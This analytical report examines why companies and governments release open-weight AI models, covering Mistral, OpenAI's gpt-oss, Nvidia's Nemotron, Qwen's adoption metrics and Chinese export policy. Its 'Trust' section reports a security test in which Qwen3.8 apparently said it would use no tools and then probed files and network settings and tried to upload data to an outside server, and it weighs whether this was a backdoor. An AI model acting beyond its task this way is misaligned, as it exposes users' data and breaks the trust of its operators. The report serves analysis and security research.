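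The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Mistral's annualized revenue had passed $400 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier. The shipping company CMA CGM had agreed to spend €100 million with Mistral over five years. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round. Mistral does not publish how much of its revenue comes from closed models and how much from installation and support.

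Mistral again released the weights of its largest model, Large 3, in December 2025, even though it had more paying customers than ever. Competition explains some of this. DeepSeek and Moonshot were already giving away models at least as strong, so Mistral would have struggled to sell Large 3 on quality alone. But Mistral had kept Medium 3 closed in May 2025, when DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were already free.

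Mistral's other products and services may have made the difference. In June 2025 it announced its own cloud, with 18,000 Nvidia chips, and it increasingly sends engineers to adapt models for large customers. Companies that use a free model need computing to run it and may want help adapting it, so open weights can now bring Mistral sales as well as attention. This is an inference from what Mistral sells, and the company has not explained its choices this way.

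Mistral still charges where it can. Devstral 2's licence excludes any company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, even for internal use, unless it reaches an agreement with Mistral. Moonshot's later restriction on Kimi K3 applies at a much lower revenue, but only to companies that sell access to models. Mistral's customers are mostly large companies that use models internally, so a restriction like Moonshot's would exempt most of them.

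### What OpenAI wanted from an open model

OpenAI published GPT-2's weights in 2019 and then released no open-weight language model for almost six years, though its leaders considered one. On 1 October 2022, Sam Altman, the chief executive, emailed the board about a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He wanted to release it before Stability AI, the company behind a popular free image generator, or anyone else released something similar. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded." Willison (2026) quotes the email, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

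An investor has little reason to fund a new GPT-3-class model if OpenAI already gives one away. When a leader releases an old or small model, R in the release condition (the harm from helping rivals) can be negative, because the free model hurts start-ups more than it helps strong competitors.

OpenAI did not carry out the plan, and Meta and Mistral soon supplied free models instead. The email is still unusually good evidence of how Altman thought about openness, because he wrote it privately. It is weaker evidence of why OpenAI released gpt-oss nearly three years later, in a very different market.

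Altman returned to the subject while answering questions on Reddit on 31 January 2025, 11 days after DeepSeek released R1. He wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness and needed a different open-source strategy. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) also reports that he said not everyone at OpenAI agreed with him and that it was not the company's highest priority. Asked about DeepSeek, he called R1 a very good model and said OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in earlier years.

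OpenAI announced its plan for an open model two months later. Brad Lightcap, then its chief operating officer, gave a commercial reason, quoted by Willison (2025). Start-ups and developers had told OpenAI they needed to retrain models for special tasks, run them on their own premises or keep full control of their data. In July OpenAI postponed the release to do more safety work. Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, explained that "this one can't be deprecated," according to The Decoder (2025). OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, after testing how dangerous a maliciously retrained version would be.

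OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) gives several more reasons. Open models would help organizations that could not afford closed ones and let researchers study how to monitor a model's written reasoning. They would also "complement our hosted models" and, because they came from the United States, help spread "democratic AI rails". The last phrase is the closest the announcement comes to mentioning China.

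### How good gpt-oss was

The larger gpt-oss model was about as good as o4-mini, a small paid model that OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. It scored 2622 on competitive programming, compared with 2719 for o4-mini, according to The Decoder. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, the two gpt-oss models scored 60% and 62%, compared with 69% for o4-mini. The gpt-oss models handled only text, and OpenAI acknowledged that they made up facts more often than its larger models.

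OpenAI gave away a useful model but had little left to lose, because GPT-5 replaced o4-mini in ChatGPT two days after the release. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) stressed that the company was keeping its most valuable intellectual property secret.

OpenAI didn't try to earn money from gpt-oss directly. Outside companies hosted the model from the first day, while OpenAI said only that it might offer access itself later. But it made gpt-oss work with the same programming interface as its paid models, and recommended the paid ones to developers who wanted images or built-in tools. A developer who starts with the free model can therefore move to a paid one easily. This may have brought OpenAI some customers, though it has published no figures.

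### Was gpt-oss a defence against DeepSeek and Qwen?

heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* interpreted the release as an attempt to stand up to Chinese competition, and the timing supports this. Altman changed his public position within two weeks of R1. The larger gpt-oss model also fits on a single server chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which put it in direct competition with the mid-sized Qwen models that many companies were adapting for their own use.

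But Altman had wanted to release an open model before DeepSeek existed, and the customers Lightcap described would have wanted one whatever China did. DeepSeek probably made the release more urgent for OpenAI.

If OpenAI released gpt-oss to defend its position in open models, it did not keep defending it. By March 2026 Nvidia had released a slightly better model of similar size, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models was better still. OpenAI does not appear to have published a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version that checks content against rules the user writes. OpenAI said it was meant to let developers change those rules without training a new classifier, which has little to do with competing against Qwen. None of the nine releases that OpenAI lists from July to early November 2026 is an open-weight model.

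OpenAI's single release still answered the complaint that a company called OpenAI published nothing, and gave American customers an alternative to Chinese models for a few months. OpenAI has since supported openness by signing a letter that Microsoft organized in July 2026 to defend open-weight models against possible American restrictions (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Nvidia and Amazon were among its 235 signatories, and OpenAI added its name later. Signing cost OpenAI no sales and did not oblige it to publish anything.

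Google has made a similar choice but has stuck to it. It has published four generations of Gemma since February 2024, all small enough to run on a phone, a laptop or a single server chip, but has never released the weights of Gemini, its flagship. Interconnects calls Gemma 4, released in April 2026, "a wild success" and expects American open models to regain users slowly from early 2027.

Google has more to gain from small models than OpenAI does. It owns Android, where models that run on the phone improve apps, and a cloud business where companies can adapt Gemma and later buy Gemini. Both businesses would give Google a reason to keep publishing small models even if this earned it no admiration. That reason doesn't extend to Gemini, which Google already uses in its own products and sells to others.

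### Why almost any model helps Nvidia

Lambert doubts that most companies can justify building open models, but he makes one clear exception for Nvidia. In Interconnects, he reasons that people who build on open models buy more of Nvidia's chips, and that Nvidia learns what those people will need next by working on models itself.

Nvidia makes nearly all its money from hardware, so in the release condition its C is large and its S is close to zero. It also has an advantage over a cloud company such as Alibaba, which loses out when customers run Qwen on a rival's cloud. That rival has probably bought Nvidia chips, so Nvidia earns money from most uses of an open model, wherever it runs. McGraw Hill's *Why AI's Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI* applies the same logic to other developers' models, arguing that Kimi K3 may take sales from American laboratories but the applications people build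 with it still need chips.

The argument has a gap, because better models often need less hardware. Nvidia announced on 1 December 2026 that its next open model, Nemotron 4 Super, would produce tokens up to five times as fast as comparable models. A customer with a fixed amount of work could then manage with a fifth as many chips. In general, if a model does g times as much work per chip and customers respond by giving it n times as much work, demand for chips rises only if

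n > g

With a fivefold gain, customers would have to run more than five times as much work before Nvidia sold them a single extra chip.

In January 2025, Nvidia's share price fell about 17% in a day because investors worried that cheap models like DeepSeek's would reduce demand for its chips. Over the following year, Nvidia's revenue grew by 65% to $215.9 billion, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. Cheaper models clearly didn't reduce overall demand, but closed developers were also buying enormous numbers of chips that year, so the figures don't show how much of the growth came from open models.

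Profiting from everyone's open models doesn't explain why Nvidia makes its own, since it could let Alibaba and Moonshot pay for them. The reason may be a risk Nvidia disclosed in its quarterly report for early 2026, that open models could reduce demand for its products if people ran them on competitors' platforms. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* mentions reports that DeepSeek had trained a new model entirely on chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. Chinese developers may increasingly design their models around Huawei's hardware, while Nvidia designs Nemotron around its own.

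Open models may also help Nvidia depend less on a few very large customers. About half of its data-centre revenue in that quarter, $37.9 billion of $75.2 billion, came from the largest cloud and internet companies. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and others are following. The rest came from smaller clouds, manufacturers, governments and other businesses. Most of these customers cannot design chips, and they are also the most likely to want a model they can download. Nvidia does not give this as a reason, though Bryan Catanzaro, one of its research leaders, told WIRED that it was in Nvidia's interest to make the ecosystem "diverse and strong everywhere."

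### What Nvidia spends and releases

The Decoder reported that Nvidia planned to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, citing a financial filing and executives' interviews with WIRED. AI Productivity's *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* traces the figure to Nvidia's total commitments for cloud computing, which Nvidia assigned in the filing to research and its own cloud service. By the end of April 2026 that total had risen to $30 billion. Nvidia said in its quarterly report that the money would mainly support research and development, and did not mention open models in that entry. The $26 billion is therefore an uncertain estimate of spending on open models, because much of the computing may go to chip design, robotics or other work, and the models' cost would also include staff and Nvidia's own computers.

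Nvidia could afford to spend the whole $26 billion on open models. That would be $5.2 billion a year, compared with $18.5 billion of research spending in the year to January 2026. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making the product, so it would need roughly $6.9 billion in extra sales each year to break even, or about 2% of revenue at its early 2026 pace. Few other developers could recover the cost of a large model with such a small increase in sales from their main business.

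Nvidia would incur some of the cost of its open models anyway. Kari Briski, who runs the company's work on them, told WIRED that training the models tests Nvidia's computing, storage and networking equipment and helps it plan new hardware. Nvidia therefore uses the same money to test its main product and to produce a complement to it.

Nvidia has moved towards larger models. Its Nemotron 3 family began in late 2025 with Nano, which has 30 billion weights and, according to Nvidia, uses up to 3 billion of them at a time. Nemotron 3 Super, which is roughly level with Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, followed in March 2026. In August, BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) relayed a report that the next generation would include a trillion-weight model meant to challenge the best open models. Nvidia expects to release Nemotron 4 Super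 in early 2027. It also publishes models for robots, self-driving vehicles and biology, all fields where it wants to sell more chips.

Nvidia shares the work with companies that want a strong open model but might not pay for one alone. Its partners on Nemotron 4 include Mistral, Perplexity, Databricks and the security company CrowdStrike, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026). They contribute data and expertise. Briski also said that open models were essential to American leadership, an argument that suits Nvidia because its exports depend on US government decisions.

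Yet Nvidia has a reason not to make Nemotron too good. A free frontier model would destroy the business of closed developers, which are some of Nvidia's largest sources of income. Nvidia's annual report says that one "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, accounted for a meaningful part of its revenue by renting Nvidia chips from cloud companies. Nvidia also invested $18.6 billion in private companies and funds in one quarter of 2026, including developers of AI models. Lambert says that open models overtaking closed ones could be an "economically catastrophic success", in which the industry's profits collapse. The industry now spends much of that profit, and of the money it raises from investors hoping for it, on Nvidia's chips.

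Nemotron has so far lagged too much behind the best paid models for this conflict to matter. If Nvidia released a free model that matched them, it would gain millions of new users but lose orders from its biggest customers, who could no longer afford them. It is unclear whether the gain would outweigh the loss.

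## Does wide adoption give a developer lasting influence?

Nvidia's history shows why a developer might want its product to become a standard. Since 2007, programmers have written AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and a company that switches to another maker's chips has to adapt and retest that software. Zuckerberg hoped for something similar when he compared Llama to Linux. An open-weight model can also become a standard, but its users can switch to another model much more easily.

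### How others build around a model

Once many people use a model, others have reason to make things for it. Programmers who write software for running models support it first, chip makers tune their software to its design, and teachers use it in tutorials. Other developers train derivative models for particular languages or professions. All this makes the original more useful to the next person choosing a model.

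Outsiders do much of this work. Unsloth, a community account, is the third-largest source of derivative models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. It publishes compressed and ready-to-retrain versions of other developers' models, many of them built on Qwen, according to a Hugging Face report that the analyst firm Constellation Research quotes.

Some of the work also helps the original developer. If a volunteer finds a way to run Qwen faster, Alibaba can use the same method. It can also apply findings from research that uses Qwen to its next model with little adjustment. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Qwen made up nearly half of the open-weight choices in research papers that used a single family of models. In the release condition, these benefits are I, the value of outside improvements.

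But the developer can't keep these benefits to itself. Moonshot based Kimi K2's design on DeepSeek V3's, so software that people had tuned for DeepSeek's model could run Moonshot's with few changes. People who convert and adapt models also gain influence. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and that these developers now affect which models ordinary users can run.

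### What a user has to redo

A company that uses a model through a hosting provider can switch to another model in minutes. Most providers accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced for its own models, so a programmer only has to change the web address, the account key and the model's name. The company should then retest its instructions, because models respond differently to the same wording and make different mistakes when they use tools.

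Switching is harder for a company that has trained a model on its own data. It can reuse the data, but it has to repeat the training. Many companies train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works only with the model it was made for. A company that runs its own servers also has to set them up for the new model, and its lawyers and security staff may have to approve it.

Suppose that switching costs K and the company expects to use the new model for T months. It gains by switching if the new model is worth at least b more per month than the old one, where

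b > K/T

If switching costs $3,000 and the company will keep the new model for six months, b has to exceed $500. If it costs $60,000 because the company has to repeat its training, b has to exceed $10,000. These figures are invented, but they show how a developer might keep customers who have adapted its model even after a rival releases a better one.

That protection mostly disappears when the customer wants to upgrade. An adapter trained for Qwen3.5 doesn't fit Qwen3.8, so a customer who stays with Qwen also has to repeat the training. If moving to the newer Qwen costs $50,000 and moving to a rival costs $60,000, staying saves only $10,000, or about $1,700 a month over six months. Good new models appear every few months, so customers often face this choice.

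The best evidence on switching comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed the service's records of more than 100 trillion tokens. Early in the study's main period (November 2024 to November 2025), DeepSeek's V3 and R1 handled over half of the tokens that went to open-weight models. By the end, no single model handled more than about a quarter, and new ones such as MiniMax's M2 had become popular within weeks. The study attributes this to "low switching friction".

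OpenRouter's customers probably switch models more than most users do, since easy switching is a reason to use it. Even so, Aubakirova and colleagues found that some groups of early users stayed with a model far longer than later arrivals did. They think this happens when a model is the first to do a particular job well. A developer can therefore keep some users for a long time, but it first has to win them with a better model.

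### How widely people use Qwen

By most measures, Qwen is now the most popular family of open-weight models. In August 2026 Alibaba said that people had downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times. This is Alibaba's own total, to date and across all platforms, as eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* explains. The figure is often misreported. Fortune (2026) said that the downloads had happened in six months, and Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, credited the figure to Hugging Face. Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on its own site in the first seven months of 2026, nearly five times Google's total and nine times Meta's.

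| Measure | Qwen | Others | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, Jan–Jul 2026 | 2.045 billion | Google 418 million, Meta 227 million | Includes automated and repeated requests |
| Derivative models on Hugging Face, Aug 2026 | 151,448 | Google 82,506, Llama about 32,000 | Includes many that hardly anyone uses |
| Open-weight tokens on OpenRouter, Nov 2024–Nov 2025 | 5.6 trillion | DeepSeek 14.4 trillion, Meta 4.0 trillion | Leaves out models that people run themselves |

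Download counts can greatly overstate the number of users. Hugging Face records a download whenever a program requests certain files, even if the program only checks that a file exists, according to Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. The site also counts automated requests and repeated requests from the same user. A software team whose test system fetches a small Qwen model 50 times a day would add about 1,500 downloads a month. Download counts can also understate use, since a hosting provider could download Kimi K3 once and serve it to 100,000 customers.

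The rate of growth also suggests that machines make many of the download requests. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 851,000 models with 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Qwen alone had nearly that many downloads in seven months of 2026. The two counts may use different methods, but the number of developers surely did not grow that fast. *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (baeke.info, 2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report, mentions that coding agents have begun to download models directly.

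Download totals are also a poor guide to the adoption of flagship models. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, and Alibaba's total covers more than 460 models of various sizes. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls downloads "a very noisy metric", though still the best available. It found that the newer developers of large open models accounted for very few downloads.

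Derivative models are a better sign of influence, because somebody had to choose a base model and work on it. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in 2026, according to Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research. But many derivatives are compressed copies or abandoned experiments, so Interconnects counts only those with more than five downloads. Alibaba claims over 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's count. Alibaba may be counting models on other platforms, or models that merely mention Qwen in their labels.

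OpenRouter measures actual use, and its ranking is different. DeepSeek's models processed more than two and a half times as many tokens as Qwen's in the year to November 2025. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13.0% of all tokens over the year, slightly below the 13.7% for open-weight models from other countries. Their weekly share rose from a low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

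By the week of 3–9 August 2026, Chinese models accounted for about half of the tokens on OpenRouter (34.25 trillion of 69 trillion), according to Zhang. This count doesn't separate open-weight models from closed ones. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. In 2025, more than half of the open-weight tokens went to role-playing and storytelling, partly because open models refuse fewer requests. The data also omits organizations that run models on their own servers, such as a bank using Qwen.

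### Llama's lost lead

Llama is the best test of whether a lead lasts. In late 2024, by Lambert's estimate, nearly all the open models in use were based on it. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that by mid-2025, Qwen had more derivatives than any other model. It counts over 113,000 for Qwen and 27,000 for Llama. The two sources measure different things, but Llama clearly went from dominance to a distant second or third within about a year.

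Llama lost ground to Alibaba's models because Llama 4 was disappointing and had no quick successor, while Alibaba kept releasing models in many sizes. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, argues that a model family with a full range of sizes is more likely to become a standard than a single large model, because developers can move from a small local model to a large hosted one without switching families.

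Licences mattered too. In a passage that Willison quotes, Lambert said that restrictive licence terms made company IT departments less likely to approve Llama and Google's Gemma than Chinese models. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed.

Some people kept building on Llama. The August figures imply that it gained about 5,000 derivatives after Hugging Face's earlier count, while Qwen gained about 38,000. Existing users can keep a model that works, but most new projects start with a better one.

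Some tools built for Llama have outlasted its lead. A programmer wrote llama.cpp in March 2023 to run Meta's first LLaMA on a laptop. The program is still widely used, but it now runs Qwen, Gemma and many other models. Meta helped create a standard way of running models at home that benefits its competitors as much as Meta itself.

Meta both fell behind and stopped publishing, so Llama's decline doesn't prove that adoption is worthless. DeepSeek kept releasing new models and kept the largest share of open-weight use on OpenRouter, although that share fell. Wide adoption probably gives a developer a good chance that people will try its next model early. If that model is poor or is never released, the advantage disappears within a year or so.

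A developer may not need to publish its flagship to keep that advantage. Alibaba withheld several of its best models in the first seven months of 2026, yet people kept making Qwen derivatives at a steady rate. Most of these people probably wanted small models they could afford to retrain. If so, the hope of setting a standard is a good reason for Alibaba to keep publishing small models but a much weaker reason to give away its largest ones.

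### Trust

A popular model can also lose users because they stop trusting it. On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a security test. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* argued that running a model on one's own computers doesn't guarantee that data will stay there.

Cohere had asked Qwen3.8 to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, a task from a Microsoft benchmark. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), it then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs were installed, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud address. The upload failed because the test computer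 had no internet connection.

Such attempts occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, and when Cohere repeated the same task, the model wrote a normal rule. But a service that handles 10 million actions a week could still see up to 100 attempts, as AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports.

Cohere could not tell whether the upload attempt was deliberate or left over from training, but training is the more likely explanation. A model trained on Alibaba's computers may have learned to upload files to Alibaba's storage, and Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said the company's own models had picked up strange behaviour in training. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the security firm Check Point tested the model further and found that it tried various destinations. A model designed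 to spy would be more likely to use one fixed address.

Critics also objected to Cohere's later tests, in which it typed the beginning of a network command and let the model finish it. At one step, this raised the share of answers containing a web address from 4% to 92%. Those tests show what the model can be led to do, but not how often it does so unprompted. But the original attempt happened without such help, and Cohere published its records so others could check them. One early sceptic who read them found strong evidence that Qwen invents suspicious addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

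Cohere competes with Qwen and sells models to governments that want to avoid foreign suppliers, so it gains if customers become more suspicious. According to the German site KIberblick, Alibaba had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October.

Users can protect themselves fairly easily by blocking a model's internet access, as Cohere did. But many agents need that access, and a cautious company may prefer another model. The shared request format, which helped Qwen win customers from Llama, would make it just as easy for customers to leave Qwen.

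## What do the Chinese, US and European governments gain from open weights?

When a customer switches from Alibaba's Qwen to Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba loses business but the Chinese government loses nothing, because both companies are Chinese. A country can therefore keep a lead in open models for years even if none of its companies can. This lead costs the government little, since the companies pay for most of the training. China, the United States and the European Union have all encouraged open weights, although some officials in Beijing and Washington now want limits.

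### Industrial use and the two feedback loops

Chinese officials and scholars of their policies link open models to four aims: wider use of AI in Chinese industry, resilience to American chip controls, goodwill in developing countries, and influence over international rules.

China's oldest aim for open-source AI is industrial use. Its 2017 AI plan encouraged open-source platforms, and its AI+ Initiative of August 2025 set targets for using AI in industry, science and public services. Open models help because factories can usually adapt them without paying a fee or asking permission.

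*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes in detail how China could benefit from open weights through two feedback loops, one digital and one physical. Luong wrote the paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

In the digital loop, a developer publishes a model, others improve or adapt it, and what they learn makes the next models better. DeepSeek, for example, used R1 to teach a smaller Qwen model to reason, and claimed that the result could beat OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance, which keeps its own Doubao models closed, adapted another Qwen model to caption videos. By Luong's count, the captioning model was the most downloaded on Hugging Face in late 2025.

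The physical loop starts when a company puts a model to work, for instance to inspect products on an assembly line. The cameras and machines produce data that isn't available on the web. The company retrains the model on this data, and the improved model can do more work, which produces more data. Small models connect the two loops, because they come from the digital loop and factories can run them on modest chips. Luong concludes that American chip controls, which target the training of frontier models, do little to slow the physical loop.

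The digital loop clearly exists, but the growth rate of Chinese open models exaggerates China's part in it. Luong reports that the number of Chinese open models rose tenfold between 2022 and 2025, from 32 to 337, while the American total rose from 213 to 622. So American organizations added more models (409, against 305 in China). Foreign developers can also use everything that Chinese developers publish.

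The evidence for the physical loop is much weaker. Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection cut repairs by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. This shows that AI is useful in a factory, but not that the factory's data improved anyone's next model. Open weights may hinder the loop, because a factory that runs Qwen on its own computers keeps its data, so Alibaba learns less from it than from a customer of its hosted service.

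Luong acknowledges part of the problem. Chinese law limits the sharing of personal data, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has called the country's good data "fragmented and scattered." The government is trying to fix this with a national register of public data and funding for open datasets. Open weights probably do help Chinese companies adopt AI sooner, but it is too early to say that these benefits lead to further ones.

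### Resilience to chip controls

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and a month later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese labs hurried to catch up, and many began by building on Meta's open models, according to Stanford HAI. American open weights therefore helped Chinese developers during the first years of the export controls.

China is still short of computing power. Luong cites an estimate that four American companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. Another estimate puts the Chinese figure at $98 billion. By Luong's figures, xAI used about 33 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max.

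*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) argues that openness partly makes up for this shortage, because developers around the world improve the models that China releases. Openness can also reduce duplicated work. Suppose five laboratories with equal numbers of chips would each need 100 days to reach a certain level. If one publishes its weights, the other four can start from there and spend their combined 400 days on something new. The real saving is smaller, since the leading Chinese laboratories usually train their own flagship models from scratch and borrow designs rather than weights.

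Foreign users who download a model run it on their own chips, which helps a country that is short of chips. Moonshot, for example, did not have enough to serve everyone who wanted Kimi K3.

Open weights may also help Chinese chip makers, who can tune their hardware and software to a widely used model. Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors that Chinese products were quickly eroding the advantage CUDA gives Nvidia. But he also said that four Huawei chips are needed to match one of Nvidia's, and that production is limited. DeepSeek could give Huawei its weights privately, so a public release mainly helps the smaller chip makers and independent programmers who would not get a private copy.

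Shared research is probably the largest of these benefits, but China cannot keep it to itself. Luong notes that step-by-step reasoning and large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, are now standard at the frontier, partly because DeepSeek made them popular. American laboratories can use the same ideas and have more chips to run them on.

### Goodwill in developing countries

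In his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). He was repeating an established position. According to China Daily, Premier Li Qiang had said a year earlier that China "actively promotes open source development."

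In his speech, Xi praised openness in general, but Alex He points out in *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* that neither Xi nor the official conference statement explicitly committed China to open-source models. This leaves the government free to restrict particular models.

The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that China had proposed in July 2025. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, which also include Indonesia, Pakistan and ten African countries. Fudan University (2026) reports that at least seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July.

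WAICO's stated purpose is to help developing countries use AI and take part in governing it. China has offered them 5,000 training places and plans cooperation centres with regional bodies such as the African Union. Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up more than a decade ago. The bank offered members loans, which take years to arrange, whereas Chinese companies had released their models before WAICO existed. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, has built a model on Qwen.

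It is hard to tell how much goodwill the weights themselves have earned. Several founding members, such as Russia, Pakistan and Cuba, had close ties with China long before Qwen. Most users in poor countries cannot run a model as large as Kimi K3, so they depend on small models or cheap hosted services. China could offer cheap access and training places without publishing the weights of any flagship model. Public weights also guarantee that nobody can take the model back, which some governments value highly.

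Companies also have their own reasons to release models at such moments. Moonshot launched K3 on the day countries signed the WAICO agreement, and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) treats the two events as part of one diplomatic effort. But the conference is China's biggest AI event, so a start-up that needs customers would want to launch there anyway.

### Influence over rules

Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argued in June 2026 that countries adopting Chinese open-weight models would "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with the models. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than promoting rules on their own, according to Cheung and Wang, who translated the article.

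A model can carry some of its developer's norms, because the developer decides which requests it refuses and how it describes disputed events. Luong notes that Chinese models may censor topics to comply with Chinese regulations. A ministry that builds a public service on Qwen could pass those choices on without noticing, but it can retrain the model or switch to another one. The request format that most hosting providers share came from OpenAI, not from China.

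Open weights also give China little leverage, because it cannot threaten to withdraw a model that a country has already downloaded. It could still withhold the next model, technical help or a place on a training course.

Strong models probably also help China indirectly. Chatham House argues that China's proposals for governing AI would attract little interest without them. Countries want to hear from a government whose companies are close to the frontier, and free models make China's case for sharing AI more believable. Chatham House expects Western governments to remain unconvinced, and none of WAICO's founding members is a Western state. WAICO has given China a place to promote its rules, but there is no sign yet that any country has changed its laws because it uses Chinese models.

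### Does the Chinese state direct the releases?

Luong describes Chinese openness as "state-directed", and the government provides a lot of help. Some provinces have offered cloud companies up to 50% off their electricity bills. Beijing subsidizes the use of models, and several local governments have invested millions in open-source AI. However, MERICS (2025), a German research institute that studies China, found that chip makers get the heaviest support. Model developers benefit from a favourable environment but get less direct support.

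Chinese companies do not seem to be releasing open weights on government orders. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, Alibaba has withheld most of its Max models, and Moonshot's first model was closed. In January 2026, Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba between engineers who wanted to release weights in full and managers who cared more about income from paid access. They could not have had this dispute if the government had already decided the matter.

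Zhipu also gives commercial reasons for releasing open models. Li Zixuan, its head of product, said in an interview cited by Cheung and Wang that the company kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Zhipu then learned from DeepSeek's success with R1 that an open model could make it famous and still bring in business. Li added that American customers would not buy access from a Chinese company, so openness was the only way into that market.

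The strongest official praise came after this success. Beijing had encouraged open-source software for years, but it adopted the AI+ Initiative seven months after R1's release, and Xi spoke a year and a half after it. Most likely, companies chose openness for business reasons and the government then saw how useful it was.

Official endorsement still matters, because a Chinese developer needs to know that the authorities will tolerate a release it cannot undo. Officials may see little danger in such releases. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that few people have the computers to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which does have them, already has better models. Because China is behind, its releases also give away few secrets.

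### Signs of restriction

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. The discussions included unreleased models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Chatham House, citing the *Financial Times*, describes the question more narrowly as whether foreigners should be able to download the weights. Officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

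The talks did not stop the next releases. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Alibaba, which attended the talks, released Qwen3.8-Max's weights in August, and the talks may have sped up that release.

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Explaining the draft in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes malicious software on its own, and to encourage open source.

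The Chinese magazine 南风窗 lists the conditions that would make a large model "restricted". It is enough for the model to meet one of these:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.
- It provides a service after training on data that the state classifies as important.

Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed the size limit. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, is below the limit but counts as one of the top ten models. A restricted model can still leave China, but the terms depend on how it leaves.

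| What the developer does with a restricted model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Continues to offer weights that are already public | Not covered |
| Publishes new weights | Automatic licence or similar easy procedure |
| Sells access through a website, app or paid interface | Not covered |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence or similar easy procedure |
| Installs unpublished weights on a foreign customer's servers | Export controls apply in full |

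The draft therefore makes it easier to give a model to everyone than to one foreign customer. A Chinese developer that wanted to install a private model at a European bank, as Mistral did for HSBC, would need an export licence and might not get one. If it published the weights instead, the bank could download them after little more than a formality. The draft gives Chinese companies whose customers insist on running models themselves a small extra reason to publish.

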